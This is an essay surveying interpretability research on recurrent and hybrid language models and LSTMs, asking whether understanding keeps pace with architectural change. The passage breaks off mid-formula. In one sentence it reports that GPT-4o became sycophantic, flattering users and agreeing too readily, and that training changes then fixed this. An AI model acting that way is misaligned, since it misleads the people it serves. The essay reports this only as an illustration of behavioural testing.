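In *The Key Handoff*, Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026) examined a task that requires two lookups. If the ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in the garden, a model asked where the ball is has to find "Alice" first and then use that name as a key to find the garden. The researchers copied the residual stream at the end of one story into another where Alice was somewhere else. The model should favour Alice's place in the second story if the copied state contained only the key, and her place in the first if it already contained the answer.

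They repeated this at every layer of twelve models, including some ordinary transformers. In Nemotron-H, an Nvidia hybrid, the copied state worked most strongly as a key just before layer 40, the last attention layer, and after that it mainly carried the finished answer. Attention accounted for 95 per cent of the change from key to answer, although only 4 of the 28 layers that move information between positions use attention. Changing the outputs of eight attention heads reproduced nearly the whole effect.

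The recurrent layers help bring the key to this point. When Kale and colleagues replaced the outputs of selected recurrent layers with those from a run about Bob, the lookup partly switched from Alice to Bob. Replacing the outputs of other recurrent layers also produced some lookup of Bob, but left the lookup of Alice nearly intact. The model therefore needs the selected layers to find Alice, but the experiment does not show that only those layers supply a key.

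So far, this agrees with Afendulev and colleagues: attention does the exact lookup. But a Mamba-2 layer can in principle do it too, because its state is a table that stores values under keys:

```
mₜ = aₜ · mₜ₋₁ + kₜ · vₜᵀ
yₜ = mₜᵀ · qₜ
```

Suppose Alice's key k is (1, 0) with the value 3, and Bob's is (0, 1) with the value 5. If we ignore the decay factor a, the state m is (3, 5), and the query q = (1, 0) returns 3. An LSTM's cell state doesn't store key-value pairs this way, because the network updates it entry by entry.

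To test whether hybrids use this ability, Kale and colleagues replaced the memories of the recurrent layers after the last attention layer with memories from a story in which Alice and Bob had swapped places. They compared the result with that from a matching story without the swap. In four of seven hybrids, the swap raised the odds of Alice's new place relative to her old one. The odds rose by a factor of 2.7 in Nemotron-H, where the effect appeared in all 200 test stories, and by less in the other three. Swapping two places irrelevant to the question changed Nemotron-H's odds by a factor of only 1.06.

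The recurrent state can therefore hold a specific fact that later layers retrieve, which seems to contradict the zero recall that Afendulev and colleagues found. The two studies tested different models and measured different things, which may partly explain the discrepancy. Afendulev and colleagues counted correct answers, while Kale and colleagues measured shifts in probability, which usually did not change the model's first choice. When Kale and colleagues left out the last attention layer's contribution at the final position, the share of stories in which the model's first choice was the place in the edited memory rose by 22 percentage points in Nemotron-H, but by only 1.4 points in the weakest of the four models.

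Architecture does not determine whether a model looks up facts in its recurrent memory. One small Nemotron model did so, but the larger model Nvidia derived it from did not. Nemotron-H also did not when the answers were numbers instead of places. A finding about one hybrid may therefore not hold even for a close relative.

### Reading concepts from the state

The tuned lens decodes only the residual stream. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, built a lens for the recurrent state as well. They calculated how a small change in each entry of the state affects the last layer's output, averaged this over 1,000 passages, and used the result to translate the state into words. They tested it on three generations of Mamba, using questions with a known intermediate step that the model does not have to write out.

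For each question, they recorded how high the intermediate word ranked among all words and converted the ranks into a score from 0 to 1. The table gives scores for Mamba-2 with 2.7 billion parameters. The last column shows a control in which they shuffled the entries of the state.

| Type of question | Residual stream | State | Both | Both, state shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several facts in a row | 0.475 | 0.557 | 0.679 | 0.431 |
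| Arithmetic | 0.460 | 0.795 | 0.807 | 0.515 |
| Correcting a typo | 0.303 | 0.706 | 0.714 | 0.350 |
| Association | 0.058 | 0.237 | 0.231 | 0.117 |
| Poetry | 0.029 | 0.101 | 0.114 | 0.092 |

The state held much that could not be read from the residual stream, except in poetry, where the combined score was hardly better than with a shuffled state. One prompt concerned the northern border of the US state where the Space Needle stands. In one layer's state, "Seattle" was the top-ranked word from the end of "Needle" to the end of the prompt. In the residual stream, it dropped out of the top 100 in every layer during "its northern border", then returned. In a question about the month whose birthstone is the emerald, however, "May" became readable only in the residual stream.

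Wang and Reid then edited the state to test whether the models use these words. Changing the intermediate word in Mamba-3's state produced the answer that matched the new word in 19 of 90 cases, compared with 1 of 90 for control directions. The same kind of edit worked in only 1 of 90 cases in Mamba-2, even though its state was easy to read. A newer method that edits both places at once put the chosen word among Mamba-2's top five predictions in 333 of 335 trials where the model only had to name it. On multi-step questions, however, this method often made the models output the edited word instead of using it to find the answer. The lens is thus a good tool at level 2, but the evidence at level 3 depends heavily on the model, the task and the type of edit.

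### Turning up most of a layer

Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, tried to improve models by steering them. In the smallest Mamba, with 130 million parameters, an analysis of the weights pointed to layer 20 as a bottleneck, where much information passes through a few parameters. They chose components of the layer's activity that varied strongly with the input, tested the effect of removing them, and multiplied them by 5 or 2. Across seven models and six benchmarks, performance rose by an average of 8.27 per cent without task-specific tuning.

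The gain is useful, but it is weak evidence about the mechanism. The selection included 668 of 768 components (87 per cent), and removing some of them had hardly any effect. The intervention is therefore closer to amplifying a whole layer than to relieving a narrow bottleneck. Mohan and colleagues also retrained Mamba with a modified design, which did better on long texts. But they made seven changes at once, including adding some attention, so the improvement cannot confirm that the bottleneck was the cause.

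### How long the tools took

Researchers began applying interpretability tools to Mamba soon after its release. According to Sharma and colleagues, Grazzi and colleagues applied linear probes to it in a February 2024 paper. The next table measures time from each architecture's release. For hybrids, it uses the release of Jamba, an early model combining Mamba and attention, and counts the account by Kale and colleagues as a partial circuit.

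| Architecture | Release | First working tool | First partial circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| RWKV | May 2023 | April 2024 (11 months) | apparently none |
| Mamba | December 2023 | February 2024 (2 months) | July 2024 (7 months) |
| Hybrids | March 2024 | 2025 (at least 9 months) | September 2026 (30 months) |

The hybrid figures depend on what counts as a tool. In 2025, Michalak and Abreu used an existing method, switching off attention heads, and found that retrieval disappeared in hybrids. Methods that treat the two memories separately came later. Afendulev and colleagues published one about seven months after the release of Qwen3.5, when Alibaba had already shown the design of Qwen4.

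### What carried over

Steering, the tuned lens, fact editing and patching all worked on the new models with little change. These tools read or change the residual stream, which Mamba and RWKV share with transformers, or the weights that write to it. Tools for following information from one position to another broke down or fell short. In these models that information passes through the recurrent state, so researchers had to build new tools: state steering, memory swaps and a lens for the state. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, from November 2026, still lists how recurrent states store and update information among the questions that research on transformers has not addressed.

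LSTMs had a recurrent state but usually no residual stream, so researchers could not split the output into a sum of contributions from dozens of layers. A tuned lens would have revealed little in a network with two layers. The LSTM state was also harder to separate into contributions from individual words. In both LSTMs and Mamba, the state is a sum of what the network wrote at each earlier step, reduced by the forget factors applied since then. What a Mamba layer writes depends only on its input, but what an LSTM layer writes also depends on the layer's own previous state, which mixes the contributions of different words.

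The missing residual stream can explain at most part of the slow progress on LSTMs, since probes and interventions do not need one, and Giulianelli, Lakretz and their colleagues used both successfully. Researchers studying Mamba in 2024 also had ready-made tests, such as the task with the names, and software they could adapt from work on transformers. The short delays for Mamba therefore reflect these existing tests and software as well as the shared design.

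## Why no circuit account of a language LSTM came before transformers took over

Researchers had a partial circuit for Mamba seven months after its release. They took much longer to find the first one for an LSTM that processes text, and by then transformers were already replacing LSTMs.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1997 | Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduce the LSTM |
| 2015 | Karpathy and colleagues find readable cells in LSTMs trained on text |
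| April 2017 | OpenAI reports the sentiment neuron |
| June 2017 | Vaswani and colleagues introduce the transformer |
| 2018 | Google releases BERT; researchers who study the insides of language networks hold the first BlackboxNLP workshop |
| 2019 | Lakretz and colleagues find the number units |
| March 2020 | OpenAI researchers begin Circuits, a series of articles that trace weights in image models |
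| December 2021 | The AI company Anthropic publishes the first circuits in small transformers |
| 2022 | Researchers study induction heads in larger transformers and find a circuit for indirect-object identification (naming who receives something in a sentence) |

So there are two things to explain: why even a partial circuit took until 2019, and why nobody has completed it since.

### When researchers switched

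Ustyuzhanin, Trofimova and Zuenko (2026), in *Citations Are Late*, had a language model read the titles and abstracts of papers on computational linguistics from 2013 to 2022 and record the kind of network in each. The share of recurrent models peaked at 43 per cent in 2016 and fell to 7 per cent by 2022. The share of transformers rose from zero to 47 per cent over the same decade.

*Exploring Academic Influence of Algorithms by Co-occurrence Network* (2026) gives similar dates by a different method, measuring how central an algorithm is in the network of algorithms that papers mention together. LSTMs first appeared at the Association for Computational Linguistics' main conference in 2013. Their influence began to decline in 2019, soon after BERT came out.

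Interpretability researchers switched to transformers at about the same time. *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* (Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen, 2019) describes the first BlackboxNLP workshop, which received 75 submissions in 2018, and mentions two that examined transformers. Ten months later, the programme printed in ACL's *The BlackboxNLP Workshop on Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* (2019) had seven titles that named BERT or transformers and four that named LSTMs or recurrent networks. This comparison is rough because most titles name no architecture.

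LSTMs therefore had about five years as a leading tool for text. Saphra and Wiegreffe date the first focused analyses of linguistic structure in neural networks to 2016, which left only about two years before BERT.

### The path from subject to verb

The circuit that Lakretz and colleagues described left out the route by which the number of a noun such as "boy" reaches the number units. Lu, Mardziel and colleagues worked out much of this route in the same LSTM in *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models* (2020). They averaged the word vectors of "boy" and "boys" to get a number-neutral noun, then calculated how much the model's preference for the correct verb form changed between the neutral noun and the real one.

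The chain rule of calculus splits such an effect into a sum over all the paths that lead from the noun through the network's gates and states to the verb. Each path contributes the product of the slopes along it:

```
effect = sum over paths of (slope of step 1 × slope of step 2 × …)
```

The same path made the largest positive contribution in every type of sentence. The noun's number enters the first layer through the candidate g, passes through that layer's cell state and hidden state, and enters the second layer through its candidate. It then stays in the second layer's cell state until the verb. Units 776 and 988, which Lakretz and colleagues had found by ablation, carried most of it.

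To test the path, Lu and colleagues replaced gate and candidate values with their averages over all sentences. The intact model was 87 per cent accurate on test sentences with a phrase such as "near the cars" before the verb. Averaging only the path's two candidates at the subject reduced accuracy to 51 per cent, about the same as guessing. Keeping those two and averaging everything else gave 70 per cent. The path is necessary, but on its own it recovers only about half of the accuracy above chance. This does not fully support Lu and colleagues' conclusion that the path accounts for most of the model's handling of subject number.

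They also did not explain what opens and shuts the gates at the right words, or follow the individual weights between the two layers. Even so, nobody appears to have traced a behaviour further through a language LSTM, and this work came out three years after the transformer.

### Too little time

The simplest explanation is that BERT arrived before researchers could finish. Transformers did not get their first circuits quickly either. In December 2021, four and a half years after the transformer was introduced in June 2017, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues wrote in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that there had not yet been a comparable project for language models. They studied only models with at most two layers, and they left out the MLPs that normally sit between the attention layers because they had had much less success in understanding them.

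By comparison, researchers found the number units four years after the first readable cells. The starting points differ, since the LSTM was already 18 years old in 2015, but few people had used it for text before 2013. By this measure, LSTM research was not unusually slow. Its incompleteness was not unusual either, since in November 2026 *Understanding AI from the Inside* still described many behaviours of current models as unexplained.

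But a shortage of time before 2018 does not explain why so little work followed. Gulordava's LSTM and OpenAI's review model are both public, so anyone can still study them. Lu and colleagues studied Gulordava's model in 2020, and De Cao and colleagues did in 2021, but few others went back to these models, probably because there was little to gain from explaining a kind of network that most researchers had stopped using.

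### Missing tools

Some of today's standard methods did not exist before transformers took over. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, researchers first applied patching to neural networks in 2020. Before that, they relied mainly on switching units off or overwriting them.

LSTM researchers also had no good explanation for why most units were unreadable. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei, who runs Anthropic, recalls that researchers there had the same problem when they turned to language models in 2021. A few neurons had a clear meaning, but the vast majority responded to an incoherent mixture of words and concepts. They called this superposition. A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons and using each neuron for several concepts. Amodei writes that superposition blocked progress until the researchers began using sparse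 autoencoders to separate the concepts. Sparse autoencoders still assume that a network stores concepts as directions, so they could miss the storage by size that Csordás and colleagues found in small GRUs.

Still, researchers found the first transformer circuits without sparse autoencoders, which became popular in 2023. They described induction heads in 2021 and the indirect-object circuit in 2022. Lakretz and colleagues studied their LSTM with ablation, linear probes and a close look at the weights, all of which were available in 2015.

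Searching for units that work together was harder but feasible. There are about 118 billion ways to choose four of the LSTM's 1,300 units, too many to ablate one by one. De Cao and colleagues instead used a gradient-based search and compared it with REINFORCE, a method from 1992 that tries random choices and makes the successful ones more likely. REINFORCE took 3.6 hours to find sets of six units that reversed the model's choice of verb in 87.6 per cent of sentences. The gradient-based search took half an hour and needed 4.3 units on average to reverse the choice in 92.3 per cent. A researcher in 2017 could probably have run REINFORCE within a day or so.

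The lack of tools therefore helps explain why nobody could list everything an LSTM represents, but it does much less to explain why nobody followed a single behaviour from input to output.

### A harder architecture

The transformer has a real advantage in how its calculation splits into parts. Because of the residual stream, Elhage and colleagues could write the output of a small transformer without MLPs as a sum of separate paths. With one layer of 12 attention heads, there are 13 terms:

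```
output = direct path + head 1 + head 2 + … + head 12
```

The direct path runs from the current word to the prediction, and each of the other terms runs through one attention head. Researchers can examine each term separately. For each head, they can also study which earlier word it attends to separately from what it copies from that word.

An LSTM's cell state looks like a sum as well. After two steps it is

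```
c₂ = f₂·f₁·c₀ + f₂·i₁·g₁ + i₂·g₂
```

but f₂, i₂ and g₂ all depend on the previous hidden state h₁, which depends on c₁. An early word can therefore affect the result by being stored, by changing what the network stores later, or by changing how long it keeps something else. The same weights also serve at every step, so an account of what a weight does has to cover every word it acts on.

This quickly becomes unmanageable, as the number of paths Lu and colleagues had to compare shows. The last column gives the main path's share of all positive contributions, a share that varied with whether the nouns were singular or plural.

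| Words between subject and verb | Paths | Share of the main path, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 33 to 47 |
| A phrase such as "near the car" | 6,946 | 5 to 10 |
| The same phrase and an adverb | 41,561 | 3 to 7 |

These paths connect whole gates and states, and there are far more paths between single units. In the transformer, by contrast, the number of terms in the sum does not depend on the length of the text, although each head attends over more words when the text is longer.

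The LSTM's architecture may also not have been the decisive obstacle. Elhage and colleagues trace the idea of the residual stream back to LSTMs and related networks. The cell state adds up information over successive words much as the residual stream does over successive layers, and the number units use it this way. LSTMs are easier to study in one respect, because their gates favour representing information in single units, whereas researchers studying a transformer must first find the meaningful directions.

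Comparing a complete LSTM with a transformer without its MLPs is also unfair, because MLPs are nonlinear and the simple sum above no longer holds once they are restored. The detailed account of the Sokoban player shows that people can trace an LSTM's weights, although that network's board-shaped state made the work easier. Mamba is also a poor test of how hard LSTMs are to analyze, because its simpler state update removes much of the difficulty.

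### A different question

Most researchers who studied language LSTMs were not looking for circuits. Belinkov and Glass (2018) surveyed the field in *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, just as BERT appeared. One question they called fundamental was what kind of linguistic information neural networks capture. Researchers can use a probe to address that question, at least in part, without working out how the network computes the information.

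The first BlackboxNLP workshop gives the same impression. Alishahi and colleagues list four dominant themes: changing the input and observing the effect on performance, decoding information from internal states, designing networks that are easier to explain, and testing networks on simplified or formal languages. None is about tracing a calculation through the weights. The organisers did value causal evidence, since they gave the best paper award to Giulianelli and colleagues, who had corrected an LSTM's states in mid-sentence. But they noted that there was no consensus on how to evaluate analysis methods, and that several submissions only checked whether their conclusions matched existing intuitions. A researcher could publish an interpretable unit or an accurate probe without tracing the calculation behind it.

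Research after the switch to transformers supports this explanation. From 2018 on, many of the same researchers studied BERT, which has a residual stream. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, they mostly examined its attention patterns, probed its states and tested its grammar on curated sentences. The new architecture alone was not enough for them to find circuits. The first circuits in transformers were found by people who asked a different question and chose much smaller models. Size may partly explain the difference, because BERT was far harder to trace than a two-layer model without MLPs.

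There were exceptions. Hupkes and colleagues had used probes to find out which procedure a network follows, and Weiss and colleagues had worked out from the equations why LSTMs can count. At the 2018 workshop, Verwimp and colleagues used gradients to measure how long an LSTM language model retains each word, and found traces for up to 30 steps. Interest in mechanisms went back at least to the early 1990s, when Giles and colleagues were extracting finite automata from small recurrent networks. So researchers already had the idea of explaining how a recurrent network computes, but few applied it to language models.

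### Two separate communities

The people who made circuits their main goal came from computer vision. In his talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chris Olah describes image networks as a good place to start. His team had found units that detect features such as curves, and had worked out how weights combine simple detectors into more complex ones. Amodei explains that one of their circuits recognises a car partly by detecting wheels in the lower part of the picture.

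According to Saphra and Wiegreffe's account of how this work became its own field, Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish it from saliency maps. These maps, then the dominant method in vision, highlight the pixels that most affect an image classifier's answer. Machine learning researchers paid much less attention to language than to vision at the time. At ICML 2020, a leading machine learning conference, more than three times as many papers cited the main computer vision conference as cited any ACL conference.

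The Circuits articles came from OpenAI, which had trained the language LSTM with the sentiment neuron three years earlier, so Olah's team could easily have studied that network. When some of them moved to Anthropic and turned to language in 2021, transformers were the obvious subject, and recurrent networks had almost disappeared from new research. The people most interested in tracing weights therefore never worked on language LSTMs while they were widely used.

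Meanwhile, researchers in language processing had built their own community. Many had struggled to find an audience before the first BlackboxNLP workshop, for which more than 600 people signed up. ACL gave the subject its own conference track in 2020. The newcomers mostly shared their results on blogs, forums and chat servers until mid-2023, and many had come to the subject out of concern about the dangers of advanced AI. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that many language researchers did not know the newcomers' community was growing, and that popular guides for newcomers often began their reading lists in 2021 or 2022. Someone who followed such a list would have had little reason to learn about the partly worked-out circuit in an LSTM.

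This history explains well why so little work was done, but not why the existing work fell short. Lakretz and colleagues read weights between units in 2019, a year before the Circuits articles, so language researchers did not need those articles to learn the method. By 2018 the field also had enough people to attempt more studies of this kind, if more of them had wanted to.

### What would separate the explanations

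The evidence best supports a combination of three causes. Researchers had too little time before BERT appeared, they focused on what networks represent, and they had little interest in LSTMs afterwards. These causes affected the same people in the same few years, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. A larger field might have asked more varied questions, and if LSTMs had stayed dominant for longer, the vision researchers might have had time to study them. Missing tools were also an obstacle, but a smaller one. How much the architecture mattered is still unknown, because nobody has put equal effort into studying an LSTM and a comparable transformer.

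Researchers could settle part of this by training an LSTM and a small transformer on the same text until both handle number agreement equally well, then giving teams of similar experience equal time to trace the behaviour. Some teams would use only methods from before 2019, and others could use any method.

| Result | Explanation it would support |
|---|---|
| The older methods are enough for the LSTM | Too little time or interest |
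| Only the newer methods work on the LSTM | Missing tools |
| Both sets of methods work on the transformer, but neither works on the LSTM | A harder architecture |

The test would be imperfect, because anyone taking part today would already know what a circuit looks like. It also could not show whether researchers had lacked time or interest. Interviews would be more useful for that, as many of the researchers are still active.

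Applying current methods to the original LSTMs would take less work, and De Cao and colleagues have begun to do this. Besides grammatical number, they studied which pronoun Gulordava's model chooses for a person identified only by profession, such as "the economist". Changing about six units at the noun reversed the choice between "he" and "she" in 95.8 per cent of cases. They also trained the search to leave the model's other predictions unchanged, which makes it less likely that these units also do something else. But they did not trace the weights that connect the units.

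No one appears to have published work applying sparse autoencoders to a language LSTM. Sparse autoencoders added little in the Sokoban network, but they might help more with language LSTMs, whose units are harder to interpret.

Unit 1150, which helps to control the gates of the number units, would be a good place to begin. It has 5,200 incoming weights across its three gates and its candidate. Explaining which of these weights make the unit rise at a subject and fall after the verb would fill the largest gap in the 2019 circuit.

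## What the LSTM case implies if architectures keep changing

LSTMs had about five years as a leading tool for text, and the first partial circuit in one came just after transformers had taken over. If architectures keep changing, the same could happen with far more powerful systems. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Transformers replaced LSTMs before anyone understood them.
2. Researchers did not understand LSTMs because they ran out of time.
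3. New architectures will arrive as quickly as before, or more quickly.
4. What researchers learn about one architecture does not carry over to the next.
5. So people will use capable systems that nobody understands.

The conclusion is probably true, but this argument is not a good reason to believe it. Lack of time was only one of the causes in the LSTM case. Also, the architectural changes that now come quickly are mostly small and leave much of the existing knowledge usable.

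### More time has not been enough

Transformers replaced LSTMs before anyone understood LSTMs at the circuit level. Lack of time was only part of the reason. Most researchers had been studying what LSTMs represent, not how they compute it, and few returned to LSTMs afterwards.

Transformers provide the strongest objection to the view that LSTMs were never fully understood because researchers ran out of time. Transformers have led the field for about eight years, and researchers have studied their inner workings far more than those of LSTMs. Yet according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, current methods leave many behaviours without a full explanation and are hard to apply to the largest models.

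Transformers have kept changing too. Many current models use a mixture of experts, which replaces each MLP with a set of smaller ones, from 8 to 256 or more, and a router that picks a few of them for each input. This makes patching harder to interpret. A value copied into one layer can change which experts later layers use, so a researcher cannot easily tell whether the output changed because of the value itself or because different experts processed it.

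GPT-2 has not changed since OpenAI released it in 2019, but as with LSTMs, nobody has a full account of how it works. The circuits that researchers have found in it cover narrow tasks, such as completing a template review. Seven years have not been enough to understand this one network, so a slower pace of architectural change would not guarantee understanding. A slower pace might still be necessary, because researchers tend to abandon an architecture once a better one appears.

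Companies already deploy capable systems that nobody understands, and they manage the risks mainly by testing behaviour. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which became extremely sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. People noticed this from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the standing instructions. As far as the public knows, neither step used circuit analysis. Potts is optimistic about interpretability in the long run, but he wrote that he could not yet point to a success story in safety.

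### Image networks as a second case

Convolutional networks, which apply the same small tables of weights to every part of an image, are a useful comparison because they stayed dominant for longer. AlexNet made them the leading method for recognising images in 2012. By 2014, Zeiler and Fergus had published pictures of what its units responded to, with edges in early layers and more complex patterns in deeper ones. These pictures are level 1 evidence, like the readable LSTM cells of 2015.

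The Circuits articles, which traced weights between such units, began only in 2020 and focused mainly on InceptionV1, a network then about five years old. Getting from AlexNet to circuits therefore took about eight years, even though convolutional networks had no serious rival until vision transformers appeared around 2021. LSTMs took about six years, from 2013 to the discovery of the number units in 2019, so an architecture can take just as long to understand when nothing is about to replace it.

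The image case also shows that studying an outdated network can be worthwhile. A circuit that recognises cars by their wheels does little to explain a language model, but the idea of looking for features and the weights that connect them carried over because some of the people who developed it moved on to transformers. Much of the work on LSTMs never reached those people. How much knowledge survives a change of architecture depends partly on whether the next researchers know about it.

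Convolutional networks are in some respects a similar case to LSTMs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that large-scale studies of superposition, features and circuits in modern convolutional networks are still limited. Circuits in these networks might separate more cleanly than in transformers, because each unit receives input from only a small part of the image, but researchers seem to have moved on before anyone found out.

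### How fast architectures change

The transformer appeared twenty years after the LSTM. No architecture has replaced it in the nine years since, although hybrids have swapped some of its attention layers for recurrent ones. This history gives little reason to expect large changes in architecture to become more frequent, but a new cause could speed them up, most obviously AI systems that design architectures.

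AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, uses language models to improve programs by repeatedly changing and testing them. *ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026) reports that AlphaEvolve made the first improvement in 56 years to Strassen's method for multiplying matrices. It also optimised FlashAttention, a program for computing attention efficiently. Such results make existing architectures more efficient to run, so they may help transformers stay in use longer.

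Other systems search for new architectures directly. ASI-ARCH, from 2025, used AI agents as researcher, engineer and analyst, and its developers reported that the number of discoveries grew with computing power. Xu and colleagues, including several of the same people, then built ASI-Evolve, which generated 1,350 candidate designs for a layer that replaces attention and needs less computation. The system produced 105 designs that beat DeltaNet, a recurrent layer designed by people. The group scaled five of those 105 up to 1.3 billion parameters and reported that the best averaged 52.0 on benchmarks, compared with 51.0 for DeltaNet and 51.4 for Mamba-2.

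Most of the 105 designs that beat DeltaNet reused known ideas. Xu and colleagues traced about half of them to a collection of notes on 100 published papers and 44.8 per cent to the system's own earlier trials. They classified only 6.6 per cent, or about seven, as novel, whereas 10.1 per cent of all the designs were novel. Roughly 4 per cent of the novel designs therefore beat DeltaNet, compared with 7 per cent of those that built on earlier trials.

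Liu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, describe a more recent search. They set up 16 agents, all running GPT-6 Astra but each with a profile in a different scientific field, and gave them 80 attempts to improve on Gated DeltaNet-2 (GDN2). This layer is a successor to the Gated DeltaNet layers in Alibaba's Qwen3.5, and like Mamba-2 it stores values under keys in a matrix m. The agents' best design, Context-First DeltaNet (CFDN), adds a vector s to whatever the query q retrieves from the matrix. In simplified form,

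```
y = s + mᵀ·q
```

The vector contributes the same amount regardless of the query, like the intercept of a regression line. At each step the layer predicts the current key's value and measures the error. It corrects s first, then adjusts m to fit the remaining error. An earlier version made the corrections in the opposite order, which improved text prediction but weakened retrieval and common-sense reasoning. One of the agents proposed the reversal based on that result.

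The table compares models with 1.3 billion parameters. The third column gives the best score on each test among GDN2 and two other layers designed by people. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The other scores are percentages.

| Test | GDN2 | Best of three human designs | CFDN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, WikiText | 16.05 | 16.05 | 15.74 |
| Perplexity, LAMBADA | 11.22 | 11.22 | 11.04 |
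| Common-sense reasoning | 52.65 | 53.90 | 54.53 |
| Retrieval, synthetic texts | 66.86 | 66.86 | 67.29 |
| Retrieval, real texts | 32.52 | 33.17 | 33.41 |

CFDN won every comparison, but some of the margins are small. More importantly for interpretability, Liu and colleagues kept the network depth, the width of the residual stream and the feedforward layers (MLPs) the same in every candidate. A tool for reading the matrix m would need an extension to cover s. Tools that read or change the residual stream would probably work as before.

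The restriction was a choice, so it does not prove that agents cannot make larger changes. Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) gave one agent more freedom in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*. Over ten weeks, it ran about 100 experiments on an unusual vision transformer in which attention works between channels instead of between parts of the image. One early idea produced about 80 per cent of the total gain on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. After that, the agent mostly made cautious changes, and the final design did not match the best models on the larger ImageNet collection.

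Safdar and Saadeldin blame most of this caution on their own procedure, which kept a change only if it immediately beat the best result so far. That rule would discard a radical design that needs several adjustments before it works. Better procedures might therefore produce bolder designs, though this was a single run with a single agent.

The models themselves have also improved. In April 2026, Yoshimura, Sun and colleagues wrote in *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* that language models struggled to generate complex architectures that worked, and tended to reuse a narrow set of patterns from their training data. By October, Liu and colleagues' agents had produced a working candidate in 63 of 80 attempts, although they only had to design one type of layer. Giving the agents different scientific backgrounds seems to have helped them avoid familiar patterns. Without those backgrounds, the search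 stopped improving after attempt 22.

The research group Epoch AI tested whether agents can invent something as good as a recent human invention. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report that the agents had to match a training method they had never seen, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Despite experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, even though they already knew of the method.

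The Epoch test covers only one invention, a training method rather than an architecture. Still, it fits the pattern in the architecture searches, where agents are good at improving a starting design but less good at finding a new approach. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Anthropic made a similar distinction in June when it reported that Claude could handle incremental work between major paradigm shifts.

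This limit may not last. *AutoResearch-RL* (2026) describes an agent that continually edits and tests the code for training a small language model, and presents it as a step towards research in which computing power, rather than researchers' time, limits the rate of discovery. But before a design discovered in a small model can replace an existing one, a company has to confirm that it works at full scale, write efficient software for it and train a new model. The number of promising designs could therefore grow much faster than the number in use.

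### What carries over

Methods can carry over to a new architecture even when findings do not. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) treats the generality of both as an open question. It notes that the vast majority of research has covered three families: convolutional image networks, BERT and its relatives, and GPT-style models. Most studies look only at transformers, so they cannot show which findings are specific to transformers. The paper recommends studying a wider range of models and looking for methods that apply to all of them.

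The evidence that methods carry over to new architectures is fairly encouraging. Some researchers argue that even tools that seem to depend on one architecture have close analogues in others. A program for editing facts in a transformer may refer to specific parts of that network, but the approach is general. It intervenes on the network to find where the information matters, then makes a small change to the weights there. The results on Mamba support this view, since fact editing worked with little change, although tools for following information between positions had to be partly rebuilt.

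A more ambitious argument is that findings about one architecture could help explain the next. Nobody can write an ordinary program that produces fluent English, or knows how even GPT-2 does it. Some researchers therefore expect the first language-capable network to be by far the hardest to understand, and the second to be easier, especially if different architectures learn similar algorithms from the same data. It might also be enough to understand one model at each level of capability, as long as people could then agree to use that model.

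This argument provides little reassurance yet, because nobody has fully understood even one language model. Some evidence also contradicts the assumption that networks learn similar algorithms. Although Mamba recalls facts at much the same places as GPT models do, GRUs of different sizes store sequences in different ways, and two closely related Nemotron models differ in whether they look up facts in their recurrent memory. Critics add that the most capable future systems may not be transformers. A transformer that researchers understood might then be much weaker than those systems, and using it instead would sacrifice capability.

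In *A case for model agnostic interpretability*, Jessica Rumbelow proposes avoiding this problem by using methods that only change a network's input and observe its output, so they work on any system, including "a set of water filled pipes". One such method covers parts of a photograph in turn and records how much each change lowers the score for "dog". Her case depends on how hard it would be to adapt existing methods to a new architecture, and on how likely a shift that would break them is. She guessed that adapting them would not be trivial and was quite uncertain how likely such a shift was.

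Later work has partly answered the question about adaptation. Adapting to Mamba took only months, which weakens the case for avoiding internals altogether. One reply to Rumbelow was that a method can apply to many architectures and still look inside them. Another used the example of a network that recognises dolphins in water by the blue background and dolphins out of water by their shape. Testing it only on photographs taken at sea would miss the second rule, whereas a circuit might show when each rule applies.

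Tests of inputs and outputs carried over from LSTMs to transformers better than anything else. Researchers could give BERT much the same kind of grammar test they had given LSTMs, while the LSTMs' number units had no obvious counterpart in BERT. But as the LSTM case showed, a high score does not show whether a network follows grammar or a shortcut. These tests are a good way to monitor systems as architectures change, but they do not replace an explanation of how those systems work.

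There is good evidence that findings about one architecture can also help people build another. Potts credits the discovery of induction heads in transformers with leading to better state-space models, including H3 and BASED. But by helping designers improve alternatives, interpretability research may speed up the replacement of the networks it studies.

More radical changes in architecture would make existing tools harder to apply. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the example of diffusion language models, which start from a rough version of the text and fill in or revise several positions at a time. Many current methods measure how an intervention changes the next word, so they do not apply directly to a model that has no single next word.

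The premises about speed and carry-over are therefore hard to satisfy together. AI systems can already produce small changes quickly, but most of the tools still work after them. Changes large enough to make the tools useless would be a serious problem, but they have been rare. The main exception would be a long series of small changes, each harmless by itself, that together produce a very different network before anyone has studied the steps in between.

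### Time in use and time to understand

A simple model makes it easier to see how these factors interact. It is only an illustration. Suppose an architecture stays in use for T years and people need L years from its introduction to understand it. The share of its life during which they understand it is

```
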